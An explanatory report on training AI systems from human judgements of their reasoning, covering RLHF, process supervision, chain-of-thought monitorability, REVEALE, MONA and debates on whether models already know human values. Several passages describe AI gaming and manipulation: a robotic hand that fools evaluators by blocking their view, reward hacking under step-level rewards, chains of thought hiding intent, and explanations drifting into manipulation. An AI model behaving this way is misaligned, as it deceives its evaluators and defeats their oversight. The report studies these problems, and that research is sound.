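# Can human feedback on AI reasoning convey human values, and can evaluators be manipulated?

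## How AI systems learn from people's judgements of their reasoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write what they want as a rule that a computer can check. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the system to produce output that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory in economics, the idea that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to prepare large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for release.

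One proposal for aligning AI (making AI systems act on the values of the people they serve) extends the method from answers to reasons. The system explains why it chose an answer, people judge the explanation, and developers train the system on those judgements. Proponents hope that people who can see the reasons will convey more of what matters to them than people who see only the result. Whether this works depends on how much information about people's values the judgements contain, and on how a system that has learned to seek people's approval affects them. In this report, an "evaluator" is anyone whose judgements feed into training, including a model that stands in for a person.

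### The training loop

The current version of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Others had already trained systems on human ratings and rankings, but in much simpler settings. The 2017 paper considers tasks such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write a reward function, a rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into a score. A crude approximation of one tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People can often recognise a good result even when they can't define or demonstrate it, but a system may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to watch. People therefore judged a small sample, less than 1% of the system's activity, and a model learned from their judgements how to score the rest.

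In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games or simulated robots. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or said they could not compare the two. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, without a formula for a backflip.

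For a language model, the loop begins when the model receives a question and writes two or more answers, each with an explanation if the design calls for one. An evaluator then says which answer is better. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare consistently. Rankings make it faster to collect comparisons. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts that the raters for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, ranked several answers to each prompt at once. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

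The developers next fit a reward model, which takes an answer and returns a number, r. They choose the numbers so as to predict the evaluators' choices, usually through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the formula converts the difference of 1 into a probability of about 0.73 that an evaluator picks A. A difference of 3 would make it 0.95, and equal scores make it 0.5. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' points to predict how often one beats the other. During fitting, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the evaluator picks A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the evaluator picks B, it is about 1.31, and the procedure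 adjusts the scores more to make that choice more probable.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters therefore do not have to keep to a consistent absolute scale. A reward model fitted to such comparisons can also rank one answer above another without containing any information on whether either is good enough to act on.

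Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when one clip is plainly better. This allowance lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. It covers only mistakes that fall equally on both sides. If most evaluators make the same mistake in the same direction, the reward model cannot distinguish it from a preference and fits it as one.

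In the last step, the system writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes highly scored answers more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* shows that the simplest form of this update is the same one that trains a model to imitate text, except that each answer is weighted by its reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Some instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

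Then the loop starts again. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true goal, because the trained system soon behaved in ways that the early clips had not shown. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical volleys. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

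### Outcomes, steps and explanations

Evaluators can give outcome feedback, which is a judgement of the final answer or result, or process feedback, which is a judgement of the steps or reasons that led to it. If a system adds up a bill and reaches the right total through two mistakes that cancel out, an evaluator giving outcome feedback would reward it, while one giving process feedback would mark the mistakes. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. It also argues that process feedback is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome feedback uses good results as a proxy for good conduct, and a system may find ways to get those results without behaving well.

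The reasoning a person reads may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. An explanation is a system's account of its reasons, given to an evaluator. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, and evaluators may never see it. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and neither an explanation nor a chain of thought is guaranteed to be faithful.

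Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought before they answer, but mostly receive no direct reward for what those chains contain. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), training shapes the chain only through its contribution to a well-rewarded final answer, so the chain may contain things that the system would lose reward for showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. This makes the chain useful to anyone checking on the system. By contrast, evaluators read a system's explanations, so training directly strengthens whatever in them wins approval.

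In practice, the separation between the answer and the chain of thought is incomplete. The same network usually writes both, so training on the answer can also change the chain of thought. If raters see the chain, it can influence their preferences, which the reward model then passes on. A technical error can also expose the chain to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* records that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that this had happened to about 8% of chains of thought. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

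Under this proposal, developers could train on people's judgements of a model's explanations, but those explanations are written to be judged. They could instead train on judgements of the chain of thought, which may be closer to how the system actually works, but this would also reward the model for writing chains of thought that please evaluators. Korbak and colleagues warn that such training might make the chain of thought less faithful, but they also think it plausible that it could make models reason more safely. They leave the trade-off open.

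### Approval and intended values

A patient with a sore knee asks an AI system which painkiller to take. One answer recommends ibuprofen and gives a clear, friendly explanation of how it reduces swelling. Another asks what else the patient is taking and suggests calling the pharmacist first. The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and does not know that combining it with ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. The patient prefers the first answer because it is direct and, as far as the patient can tell, true.

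That preference is the patient's approval, the judgement an evaluator actually gives. The patient's intended values are what the patient would endorse with full information and enough thought, and by those values the second answer is better. The patient wanted all along to be rid of the pain without coming to harm. But the training data record only that the patient preferred the first answer, so the reward model raises that answer's score. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a reward model learns from human approval, not from a true measure of how desirable an output is, so a system can benefit from the difference.

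The gap is likely to be widest where the system knows more than its evaluators. In its Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks researchers how to get good outputs when the raters, and any AI assistants helping them, know less about the task than the model does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval "does not indicate correctness" on open-ended research tasks that people find hard to check, so direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for them.

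### Two questions

Training an AI system on people's judgements of its reasoning raises two questions that have to be answered separately. The first is whether the judgements contain enough information to identify the values the evaluators intend. The second is whether the training teaches the system to influence the evaluators, and so corrupts the judgements it learns from.

People's choices can leave their values unclear even when nobody has influenced them. Suppose a panel of patients compares treatments honestly and no explanation can sway them. If every quicker treatment they see is also less painful, it will be impossible to tell from their choices whether they care about time or pain, however many comparisons they make.

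The first ten thousand comparisons might reveal what the patients value, because the early explanations are plain and the patients can follow them. Training then moves the system towards anything that raises its score further, which may include sounding more confident or leaving out an awkward side effect. If the patients' new judgements reward these changes, later comparisons are no longer a reliable guide to what the patients value.

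Manipulation here means raising an evaluator's approval by something other than the merit of what is being judged, whether or not the system intends it. It can arise in very simple systems. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object and was judged by evaluators who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, so that it appeared to be reaching for the object. Nothing suggests that the hand was aware of being watched. The evaluators could not distinguish this movement from actual reaching, and training settled on the movement that earned approval without doing the task.

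The hand example also connects the question of whether feedback can convey values to the question of whether evaluators can be manipulated. If evaluators' judgements don't separate good reasoning from reasoning that only looks good, training won't favour the good kind, and may favour the other if it is easier to produce. Developers can't simply stop collecting feedback before this happens, because the Pong result shows that a reward model trained only on early behaviour can go wrong. Fresh feedback repairs the reward model, but by then the evaluators are judging output that training has shaped to please them.

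### How developers collect feedback in 2026

People still give part of the feedback. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says that training after the initial phase aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how the company wants the model to behave, so the workers' choices are not the only expression of values in training. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system, and think that researchers have studied the psychology of that judgement far too little.

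AI judges now give much of the rest of the feedback. A developer can prompt a strong language model to score an answer or choose between two, and use its verdict in place of a person's. Many developers also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable answer. Kili Technology, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data labelling, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a model that writes out its evaluations to train DeepSeek-V4 on hard-to-verify tasks, and that this reduced the need for human labels. These methods still involve human judgement. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) observes that several rubric methods often depend on reference answers or preference data that someone had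 to supply. An AI judge can inherit the blind spots of the people who supplied them, and can also have blind spots of its own.

For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly replace human preferences with automatic checks, rewarding the system when its answer is correct or its code passes the tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models. But Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, note that many realistic language tasks lack a reliable automatic check, so developers rely on human feedback for them. Judging whether advice was fair, kind or worth its risks is one such task, so the proposal to teach values through judged explanations still has a use.

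### Three views

Researchers disagree about how much that proposal can achieve. Some think that human judgements of a system's reasons, as well as its answers, can give it enough information to learn human values. Others think that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from their training text and need only a little feedback to act on it. Still others think that feedback teaches a system what its evaluators approve of, and that training harder on it widens the gap between that approval and human values.

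## The view that judging reasoning can teach human values

People who think that judging reasoning can teach human values argue that different sets of values can lead to the same choice in every case an evaluator has seen, but for different reasons, and that an evaluator can distinguish them by judging the reasons. In the earlier example, every quicker treatment was also less painful, so the patients' choices could not show whether they cared about time or pain. If the system recommends a treatment because it takes only a day, and the patients reply that they would gladly wait a week for something that hurt less, their reply shows that they care more about pain than time.

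### Approving actions in advance

An early version of the idea appears in *Approval directed agents* (2014) by Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons. He imagines a person, Hugh, overseeing a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed machine instead takes whichever action it predicts will achieve a particular result, such as winning a game or finishing a building.

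Christiano thinks guiding a machine by approval has two advantages over giving it a goal. To give a very capable machine a safe goal, its designers would have to work out beforehand what they want in situations nobody has met. Hugh only has to judge the action in front of him, so he can handle unforeseen cases as they come up. Mistakes should also do less harm. If Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless assistant, and Hugh will probably notice. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it with all its ability and would have a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it.

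For this to work, the ratings have to contain a lot of information. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh needs to convey how much worse one action is than another. If he would instead rate the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because it adds only a few minutes, and 1 when it isn't, the detour's expected rating is about 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. Christiano adds that Hugh will find it easier to give useful ratings if he understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

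Hugh might still give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and a machine that searched for high ratings might find such actions. Christiano proposes extending approval to the machine's reasoning as well. Arthur, the machine, would choose which calculation to run or line of thought to follow by asking whether Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh would not approve of a search for ways to fool him, so Arthur would not carry one out, provided that Hugh, or a good model of him, actually judges the steps.

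Christiano accepts that the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the scheme's results, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. To address this, Christiano proposes starting with a person and a simple machine, then strengthening both together, giving the overseer more capable assistants at each stage. *Approval directed agents* argues that if Arthur turns out to be more intelligent than Hugh expected, the only problem is some wasted intelligence, which trial and error can fix.

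Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training scheme that Christiano later built on this idea, but thinks the idea itself may be sound. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he argues that people already behave this way when they act out of pride. A man who prides himself on his honesty usually admires somebody who values honesty. He could perhaps trick that person into thinking him honest, but the plan repels him as soon as he considers it, because he imagines what the person would think of it. This imagined judgment comes before the trick has had a chance to fool the real person.

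Byrnes offers pride as evidence that a mind can work like this, but says he doesn't know how to build a safe AI system on the same principle. A person considers millions of plans a year in ordinary life. An AI system would consider far more plans than people could inspect, so a learned model of the overseer would have to judge most of them. He leaves open what happens when the model's judgments differ from the overseer's.

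### Judging work that has no results yet

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, makes a more practical case. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and wanted to know what kind of training would suit such a tool. Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train a whole system on the score of its final results. At the other, they divide a task into steps people can understand and give feedback on each step. An AI adviser to a business, for example, could learn from the hires and product launches that turned out well, or from those a well-informed supervisor thought wise beforehand.

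Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that many important tasks produce no results to learn from, or produce them too late. Developers can't wait 30 years to find out whether a forecast about vaccines was right before training an AI system further. People often trust work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. If developers train only on results, systems will improve fastest at tasks where results come quickly, such as persuading people in short conversations.

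The other half of Ought's argument is about gaming. A developer who wants a good long-term result has to measure something that stands in for it. As systems become more capable, the easiest way to raise that measure may be to interfere with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce it. If evaluators instead reward a step because they can see why it makes sense, the system gains nothing by interfering with the final measurement.

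In Ought's example of a good process, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements first settles what benefits she hopes for and how she will decide. Then she looks for studies, checks whether the participants resembled her, discards unreliable studies and combines the rest. If an AI system did this work and reported only "take the supplement", she could do little more than accept or refuse. Seeing the steps would let her object that the system had looked for gains in athletic performance when she only wanted to feel less tired, which would convey something about what she values. But most of the other steps concern evidence, and feedback on them would teach good research practice to a system with almost any values.

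Ought acknowledges that developers can nearly always improve a system's score on a given measure by training all its parts together on that measure, though the parts then no longer have separate roles that a person can follow. Systems built this way replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing, and performed much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore considered it an open question whether process-based or outcome-based methods would prevail, and urged researchers to develop process-based ones before they were needed.

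### How an explanation exposes the wrong values

Neither essay reports an experiment. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) analyse and test a version of the idea in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*. Their method, REVEALE, starts with a system that has learned a reward function from rankings of recorded behaviour. The system explains that reward function, a tester accepts or rejects the explanation, and the system revises what it has learned.

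Their main example is a self-driving car. In the recordings, the driver always stops when a person is crossing the road with dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. Four reward functions fit these recordings equally well:

- stop for pedestrians, and take no account of dogs
- stop for pedestrians who have dogs with them
- stop for pedestrians and for dogs
- stop for any object, including leaves and plastic bags

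The people who made the recordings intended "stop for pedestrians and for dogs". A car that learned "stop for pedestrians who have dogs with them" might hit a loose dog. More recordings from the same streets might never include a loose dog, and staging that situation would be dangerous.

The tester does not need to stage that situation and can instead ask the car to explain its reward in a scene that the recordings do contain, a person with dogs in front of the car. The car gives a number for how much each feature of the scene contributed. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives sample numbers for the wrong reward function: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the combination of the two, and 0.1 for other objects. A tester who only watched the car would see it stop and find nothing wrong. The numbers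 show that dogs count for little unless a person is with them, so the tester rejects the explanation. The car then explains another reward function that fits the recordings, and the tester picks the explanation that is closer to the right reasoning. The tester must know that dogs matter in their own right, but need not have thought of stray dogs beforehand.

REVEALE combines the recordings and the tester's verdicts with this rule:

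P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

R is a candidate reward function, D stands for the ranked recordings, and C for the verdicts on explanations. P(R) is the candidate's probability before any evidence. P(D | R) is the probability of the rankings if the candidate is correct, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used in reward models for chatbots. P(C | R) is a fixed positive number if the candidate's explanations fit every verdict, and zero otherwise. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1.

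Suppose the car's four candidates start with a probability of 25% each. The recordings don't change these probabilities, because all four candidates predict the rankings equally well. The tester then prefers the explanation for "pedestrians and dogs" to the one for "pedestrians who have dogs with them". The second candidate's probability falls to zero, as does that of any candidate whose explanation is more like the rejected one than the preferred one. If the other two candidates aren't eliminated, the remaining three each have a probability of one third, and the tester judges another pair.

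### How many comparisons this takes

Mahmud and colleagues calculate how quickly such verdicts narrow the field when the reward is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum of the features. An explanation then amounts to a list of weights. A ranking of two random explanations rules out, on average, half of the reward functions that were still possible. After k rankings, a fraction 1/2^k remains. To remove x% of the ambiguity, it is therefore enough on average to have

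k = log2(1/(1 − x/100))

ranked pairs. Removing half of the ambiguity takes one pair. Removing 90% takes four, because the formula gives 3.3, and removing 99% takes seven, because it gives 6.6.

The seven-comparison result is weaker than it seems. The formula measures ambiguity as a volume, the share of all possible weightings that the tester has not yet ruled out, and does not include the number of features. If seven comparisons remove 99% of the volume by shrinking the possibilities evenly in every direction, each weight keeps about 32% of its original range with four features, but more than 95% with 100 features. The proof also requires explanations that point in random directions, which Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge may not happen in practice. Their experiments used 64 ranked pairs for linear rewards and 256 for more complicated ones.

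They also prove that, in the linear case, one correct explanation removes all the ambiguity if the tester supplies it instead of the car. This is true almost by definition because the explanation is the list of weights, and a tester who could write out the correct weights would have little need for a method of learning them.

### Results on five simulated tasks

Mahmud and colleagues tried REVEALE on five small simulated tasks. The training data for each task contained a trap, usually two features that always appeared together. The researchers compared systems that learned from rankings of behaviour alone with systems that also received feedback on explanations. A gradient explanation shows how far each feature pushes the reward up or down. A saliency map shows how strongly each feature affects the reward, but not in which direction. The scores below are averages over 60 runs, and higher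 is better.

| Task | Trap in the training data | Rankings only | With ranked gradient explanations | With ranked saliency maps | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water always lies in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs never appear without people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Lava never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
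| Route planning | Roads with good phone reception tend to have bad accident records | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Coins and enemies always have the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With gradient explanations, four of the five systems scored almost as well as if they had known the true reward. In route planning, the feedback closed about two thirds of the gap to that level and prevented the worst failures, raising the lowest score from −24.0 with rankings alone to −4.7 with ranked gradient explanations. More rankings of behaviour could not have produced these gains. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 recorded trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for the others, because additional recordings from the same source contained the same trap.

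DogWalk also shows that an explanation can do harm. Feedback on saliency maps led to a far worse score than no explanation, because the maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the reward. A tester could reasonably approve such an explanation even though the system had the sign of the reward backwards.

The good results depend on conditions that a chatbot and its evaluators may not meet. The guarantees apply only to linear rewards, although two of the five tasks used neural networks and a less strict version of the rule. The features also have to include whatever people care about. If the car has no feature for dogs, evaluators' judgments can't teach it to give dogs any weight. REVEALE computes each explanation directly from the reward function that will guide behaviour, whereas a language model writes its explanations, which may not reflect what produced its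 answer.

The analysis also assumes a tester who is always right. When P(C | R) drops to zero after a single conflict, one mistaken verdict eliminates the correct reward function, and no later verdict can restore it. Christiano's 2017 method, by contrast, allowed for some random answers. Mahmud and colleagues describe no human testers, and their 2024 follow-up leaves both guarantees for an inaccurate tester and explanations in ordinary language to future work. REVEALE therefore shows that judgements of reasons can distinguish values that behaviour cannot, but it shows this only for cases where both the explanation and the judge are reliable.

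### Robots that explain themselves to people

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested human judges by recruiting 135 people to play a game in which each commanded three robot scouts. The scouts had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. They could also save time, explore more of the map, investigate suspicious devices or collect resources, but these goals competed with one another. The researchers gave each participant percentages that fixed how much each goal was worth. The scouts could not see these percentages and had to infer them.

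In each of a game's roughly 18 rounds, every scout proposed a route, which the participant accepted or rejected. The scouts' program assumed that accepted routes probably suited the participant's priorities better than rejected ones. It also assumed that participants were trying to teach, and so favoured responses that would move the scouts' estimate closer to their true priorities. This let the program learn from the responses participants could have given but didn't, as well as from those they gave.

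Yuan and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also read a short reason, for example that a route was among the top 1% for saving time. The third read a fuller account of what the scout would give up and how its estimate of the participant's priorities had changed. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, so any difference in what they learned had to come from how people responded.

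The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals tie, the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order. The advantage of explanations appeared a quarter of the way into the game and lasted to the end. People who knew why a scout proposed a route gave more informative answers, even though they could only say yes or no.

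Giving participants full rather than brief explanations had no statistically significant effect on what the scouts learned, though participants who read the full version understood the scouts' estimates better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may have left people with too little attention to use the extra detail. Another possibility is that participants couldn't express it through three yes-or-no answers, which allow only eight combinations per round. Neither kind of explanation changed how much participants trusted the scouts.

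The experiment is clearly limited as evidence about values because participants saw their priorities on the screen as percentages. They did not have to work out what they valued or express values they found hard to put into words. The scouts' program adjusted its explanations to participants' satisfaction ratings, but the estimates it gave in them were its actual ones. The improvement from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore came from honest explanations to people who already knew the right answer.

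### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

The best-known early test of process feedback on language models was in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. It trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether the final answers were correct. It then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the one trained on answers did so for 72.4%. Picking the most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

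The result made process reward models popular for a time. Labelling each step helps because it shows where a solution went wrong, not just that the final answer was wrong. But competent labellers agree on whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, because that is a question of correctness. The experiment shows that step-by-step judgements can carry more information, but not whether they carry more information about values. OpenAI also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the language model to score well on them, so the experiment could not show whether a system would learn to write steps that merely looked right.

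Developers then moved away from rewarding individual steps and towards automatic checks on final answers, which now dominate the training of reasoning models. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model listed process reward models among the methods that had not worked well. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. They also reported that using a reward model for steps led to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining the model took extra effort. The model still helped to pick the best of several finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used its own.

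This history supports Ought's fear that developers would train on outcomes wherever they could measure them. It also weakens the claim that process supervision can't be gamed, because a reward model that predicts people's verdicts on steps is also a measure. Ought's other argument holds up better. Developers lost little by moving away from process feedback in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but no such check exists for a 30-year forecast or a decision about whose interests should come first.

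### What the overseer cannot foresee

Christiano accepted that approval would limit a system to what its overseer could appreciate. Byrnes thinks this limit could leave the system close to useless. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he examines a version of the proposal he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The system thinks in isolation, up to a time limit, and then proposes a single step. Before anyone carries out the step, an auditor may rate how sensible it looks, and training reinforces only the thinking that led to that proposal. Training never depends on whether the project succeeds, so the system has no incentive to make it succeed, and the project advances only as far as auditors can recognise which steps will advance it.

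Byrnes imagines a system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but to know that, an auditor would need to understand the design so far, as well as aerospace engineering and metallurgy. The auditor has to do more than find the proposal reasonable. They have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing, because only their ratings lead the system to choose one over another. In the extreme case, checking a step would take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

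Some useful steps also depend on gaps in the system's knowledge. In another of Byrnes's examples, a system working on laser sensors for cars requests $225 to buy a safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. An auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but cannot see whether the system is. If such requests get high ratings, the system will make them whether or not it needs the information. Other good steps have no reasons that people can follow. Byrnes's example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and human experts would not have recommended. He argues that an AI system under process supervision could not take such actions in the real world.

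Byrnes thinks that judging reasoning might prevent very capable systems from doing anything of significance. For the systems of 2023, he thinks it might not limit what they can do, and might even help them. His concern is with a future kind of AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, and he says his conclusions may not carry over to language models. He also worries that his complaints have good answers that he has not found. He still saw the problem in 2026, when he pointed out that an overseer's judgement doesn't help with a plan whose central concept the overseer has never heard of.

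Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA* (2025), defend a training method built on the same idea. They were not writing in answer to Byrnes, but they accept the same drawback, that developers would lose systems with incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good. For systems far beyond human ability, they consider this loss worthwhile because people could not tell those plans from harmful incomprehensible ones. They also think the loss is smaller than it looks. A system held to strategies that make sense to people can still work at a speed and scale that people can't match. It can also find a new strategy and explain to its evaluators why it would work. The evaluators could spend thousands of hours studying the likely consequences of an action, or draw on organised forecasting and the assessments of other AI systems.

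This answers some of Byrnes's examples better than others. An unusual move in Go would be acceptable if the program could explain it well enough for an expert to see its point. The email to the bolt supplier would be acceptable if the explanation gave the auditor the relevant design history, which should take less time than redoing the work. The request for $225 is harder to justify this way, because an auditor could study lasers for a year and still not know whether the system was telling the truth about its uncertainty. In each case, the capability that Farquhar and colleagues hope to keep depends on explanations that show evaluators something they would otherwise have missed. Byrnes expects training for high ratings to make those explanations more elaborate, and to turn them into subtle manipulation or plain falsehood where auditors cannot check them.

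## The view that models already know human values and need little feedback

Developers train a language model to predict text before they collect people's judgements of its answers. Much of that text records people praising and blaming one another, complaining, apologising and explaining what they care about. Some researchers conclude that a model good at predicting it must already represent human values. If they are right, feedback only needs to select a concept the model already has and connect it to its behaviour, rather than teach the model values it lacks. Evaluators who couldn't follow the design of an aeroplane might still be able to give that feedback, because a few clear cases could be enough.

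### Why a predictor might contain human values

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He begins with the difficulty that a model's ability to predict people's behavior isn't enough to locate their values in it. If a computer simulated every molecule in a group of people, it could predict anything they did, so their values would be somewhere in the simulation, but nobody could identify the relevant part and tell another machine to pursue it.

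A molecular simulation of a forest likewise contains trees without representing them separately. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often do, with a single artificial neuron or a simple pattern across a few that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest. The position of each molecule in the bark makes no difference to somebody across the field. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it relies on such summaries. Wentworth thinks "human" is also such a summary, and that it includes values, much as "tree" includes branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

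Developers would then train such a system on feedback about what people want. The easiest way for it to score well might be to use the representation it already has. Wentworth puts the chance of this at 10–20% if the representation exists. Multiplying that by the chance that it exists gives 7–14%, and his own overall estimate for the short term is about 10%. He still takes the route seriously because success would produce a system that pursues a basically correct model of human values and could help people design its successors.

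Matthew Barnett is more confident that models know human values. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) responds to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that human values are too complex to write down. In one of their stories, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Barnett replies that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He adds that developers can ask GPT-4 about an outcome and use its answer, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He expected later models to provide an adequate "human value function", a rule that rates how good an outcome is.

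Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). In passages quoted in the critical reply *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, they argue that values can't be very complex because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Science can keep growing more complex because people divide the work, they say, but each child has to learn morality from scratch. They therefore expect an AI system to learn morality early, and then to want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

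Differences in innate drives weaken the comparison with children. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that children become kind largely because evolution gave them drives to fit in and to imitate people they admire. A language model has no such drives, though it has read far more than any child. Byrnes adds that feedback on a chatbot approximates the preferences of adults, which differ from the drives that produced them. He finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for systems trained like today's language models, but also the pessimistic ones, and he says Pope and Belrose's essay would not apply to other kinds of AI.

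### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model has 1,000 ready-made concepts that could guide its behaviour, all equally likely at the start, and one of them is "what people value". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, so each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking out one concept takes

log2(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

because ten halvings reduce 1,000 to about one. Ten well-chosen comparisons would do it if evaluators never slipped. A million concepts would need 20 bits, and a billion would need 30.

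Conveying values to a model that knows nothing about them could take far more feedback than selecting a concept it already has. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* guesses that a description of human values would fit in less than a gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits. Even a description a thousand times smaller would take 8 million perfect comparisons to convey, at one bit each. The view is attractive mainly because developers can easily collect the much smaller amount of feedback needed to select a concept.

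The model needs even less feedback if it assigns human values a high probability from the start. Selecting a concept with a starting probability of p takes log2(1/p) bits, so a concept that starts at 1 in 8 takes three bits. Belrose and Pope's claim that values are easy to learn is in effect a claim that p is large.

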